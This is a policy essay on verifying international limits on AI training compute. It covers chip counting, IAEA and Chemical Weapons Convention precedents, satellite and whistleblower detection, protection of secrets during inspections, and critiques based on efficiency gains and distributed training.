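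Chips are much harder to count at a gate than missiles. A silicon wafer has room for about 60 chips the size of an H100. If three-quarters of them work, a standard carrier of 25 wafers, which one person can lift, holds about 1,100 working chips. A single missed carrier could hold enough chips for five runs of 10²⁵ operations each.

Those chips would still need fast memory and packaging, so inspectors could count again at the packaging plant, where each accelerator becomes a separate item they can register. They would also have to count the rejects, because a factory that reported 70 per cent of its chips as working when the true figure was 75 per cent could keep the difference. A data centre could similarly sell chips and report them as broken.

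Koopmanschap and Barten think monitoring new chips could work today. A secret factory for leading AI chips would be too large and complex to build for now, and a government could halt production at any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor. But their analysis covers only technical feasibility. Most of the relevant factories are in Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory, so the parties might struggle to agree on who should invite the inspectors.

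### What the IAEA missed in Iraq

Iraq accepted IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material in 1972. In the 1980s, inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year, checked Iraq's declared reactor fuel and found it in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly working on ways to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The inspectors didn't go into those buildings because routine inspections covered only agreed points where Iraq had declared material.

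Iraq's secret nuclear programme came to light after the country lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council demanded access to any site. That June, inspectors photographed trucks leaving a military base near Fallujah with equipment for separating uranium, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Inspectors had counted Iraq's declared fuel and found it still there, but the count had not covered the rest of the country.

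*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that the IAEA could already ask for a special inspection when it lacked the information to do its job. When the IAEA asked for one in North Korea in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Also in 1993, the agency began a reform, called "93+2" because it hoped to have proposals ready in two years. It introduced some measures under its existing powers, but the rest needed new legal authority. Its board approved the model text for that authority, the Additional Protocol, only in May 1997, about six years after the discoveries in Iraq, even with a recent scandal to speed up the process. The table compares the protocol's main rights with what a chip agreement might need.

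| Right under the Additional Protocol | Possible equivalent for chips | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Information about mines, research and factories that make enrichment equipment | Information about chip factories, packaging plants and new data centres | The state writes the declaration |
| Access to any building on a nuclear site, with as little as two hours' notice during an inspection | Access to any room at a declared data centre | Inspectors who aren't already on site must give 24 hours' notice |
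| Access to other places to take environmental samples | Access to a building that may hold undeclared chips | A state that can't provide access may offer a nearby place or other means |

Each state then has to bring its own protocol into force. More than 140 have done so, some after long delays. The United States signed in 1998 but didn't bring its protocol into force until 2009, and it kept the right to exclude activities for national security reasons. Iran applied the protocol for two periods without ratifying it and stopped in 2021. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls the protocol's voluntary nature a basic weakness because the states that cause most concern can decline the most intrusive inspections. A chip agreement could avoid this by making broad access a condition of joining, although fewer states might then join.

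### Searching for undeclared sites

Even with wider access, inspectors have to know which sites to inspect. Satellites can help them find large data centres, mostly because of the cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which a program examining satellite images recognised every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A 10-megawatt site stands out because it needs large cooling towers on a fairly small building, and in the United States only 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A 1-megawatt site can use the same kind of chillers as a hotel or a supermarket.

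The sites in this test weren't concealed. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a state hid its data centres, inspectors couldn't rule out sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents.

People may be a better source of evidence about a secret project than satellites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 people whom OpenAI credited for GPT-4 and 1,254 whom Google credited for Gemini. Suppose 500 people know about a secret project, and each independently has a 1 in 500 chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one reports it that year is 1 − (499/500)⁵⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. With 50 people, it falls to about 10 per cent. A state would therefore try to keep the group small and carefully vetted, which would be easier if AI systems did more of the engineering.

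National intelligence agencies would probably supply many of the leads, as they have for the IAEA. An accusation from a rival's spies isn't proof, so inspectors need a right to visit the suspected site. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year at nuclear facilities on an agreed list, and the visits stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. This makes it a weaker precedent than Rahman suggests in citing 18 inspections a year from 2011 to 2022.

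The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer match because a member can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory. The host gets 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country and can take up to 108 more hours to admit it to the site. Those five days are long enough to empty a small data centre, but inspectors may watch the exits and check departing vehicles while they wait, which would help them catch anyone removing 130-kilogram servers. No state requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because an accuser who finds nothing loses credibility.

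### Protecting secrets and preventing sabotage

Even an honest state has reasons to fear inspectors, who might learn how its data centres work, copy an AI model or leave something behind. Such fears have blocked agreements before. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control during the Cold War, and that American drug companies lobbied against biological weapons inspections in the 1990s because they feared losing trade secrets.

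The Additional Protocol lets a host protect commercial secrets through "managed access". The host may cover equipment, choose the inspectors' route or keep them out of a particular room, but inspectors must still be able to answer the question they came to investigate. In 2004, Brazil refused to show the IAEA the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant. They agreed that the centrifuges would stay covered but inspectors could check the pipes and valves around them.

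At a data centre, the operator could cover screens and cable labels, remove customers' names from the records and copy all the work off a server before handing it over. Inspectors would need to see the accelerator boards and get a signed reply from each chip, but they wouldn't need access to the models or the customers' data. Staff from the host country would accompany the inspectors throughout, as in nuclear inspections.

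The instruments need as much scrutiny as the people using them. The host may suspect that a signature reader brought by the inspectors contains malicious software, while the inspectors may suspect that one supplied by the host reports every signature as valid. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends using simple, open designs that both sides have examined, and having each side take apart a random sample of the devices.

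Suppose the inspectors bring 20 identical readers, the host picks four at random to dismantle, and the two sides then draw one of the other 16 to use. If the inspectors had altered ten of the 20, the chance that the host would find none of them is about 4 per cent. If they had altered only one, the host would probably miss it, but the chance of drawing it for the inspection would be only 5 per cent. The host should keep the reader afterwards, or at least its memory, so that it can't carry data out of the building.

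To check for alterations, a joint team could pick 20 chips at random from a shipment of 10,000 accelerators, examine ten immediately and lock the other ten in a store that needs a key from each side. Anti-doping agencies similarly store athletes' samples, which they can retest for up to ten years. A state that had altered every chip would risk detection by methods developed while the chips were in storage. At $30,000 each, the 20 chips would cost $600,000, or 0.2 per cent of the shipment's value. Testing them would be unlikely to reveal an alteration to only a few chips in the shipment.

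Even a covered corridor may give inspectors too much access to a military data centre. Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking owners to hand over randomly chosen chips at short notice. Inspectors could name the chips from the registry and examine them at a neutral laboratory, without seeing the data centre. The state might refuse to take the chips back in case someone had tampered with them, so the agreement should provide for replacements. Handing over a chip would show that the state still had it, but not how it had been used.

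### The case against relying on chips

Critics argue that chips are becoming a poor measure of what a country can do with AI. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company that produced a highly competitive model at far lower cost than its American rivals, largely through better methods. The article is about export controls, but its argument also applies to treaties. Rahman estimates that training DeepSeek's V3 model took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so a limit of 10²⁵ would have allowed it.

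More efficient training methods reduce the number of chips a cheat needs but don't remove the need for them. DeepSeek still trained V3 on about 2,000 Nvidia chips. But inspectors would have to look for ever smaller thefts, and the cost of sampling would rise steeply, so these efficiency gains are probably the critics' best argument.

Distributed training is the other main objection. A developer could spread a training run across many small sites connected by ordinary internet, each too small to require declaration under an agreement. Rahman calculates that $1.6 million of hardware could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ operations this way within about two years. The hardware would cost $31 million for a limit of 10²⁵ and $3.8 billion for 10²⁶. These larger figures are uncertain because the biggest published run of this kind that he cites used about 5 × 10²³ operations, half the lowest limit.

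Spreading a run across many sites makes it difficult to find from the air, but it doesn't help a cheat get past a count of chips. Rahman estimates that a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about three times as much when spread out as it does in one place, mainly because it needs more hardware. If the cheat has to take those chips from a declared stock, the extra chips make the theft easier to detect. A count loses this advantage if the cheat already has undeclared chips.

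Rahman also proposes that owners register any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s, regardless of its speed. This would raise the cost of an illicit run of 10²⁵ operations by about half and require roughly five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, so more people would have a chance to report the run. *The Closing Window* (2026) also considers lowering the size limit for unmonitored clusters, but warns that this would make tracking harder and more intrusive. It also suggests asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Rahman thinks that would fail because the traffic could pass for ordinary household use.

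Harack and colleagues concluded that states could verify rules for data centres after a few years of serious work, even allowing for distributed training and rapid progress in methods. Their conclusion depends on equipment that nobody has yet built and tested for the purpose, including a data centre that both sides trust.

Governments may have little time to act, because chip production is likely to spread to more companies and countries. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that on-chip counters would be in place between mid-2032 and the end of 2034 if work began in January 2027. Governments could start registering new chips at factories and ports long before then, and each year they wait adds to the number of unregistered chips they would later have to find.
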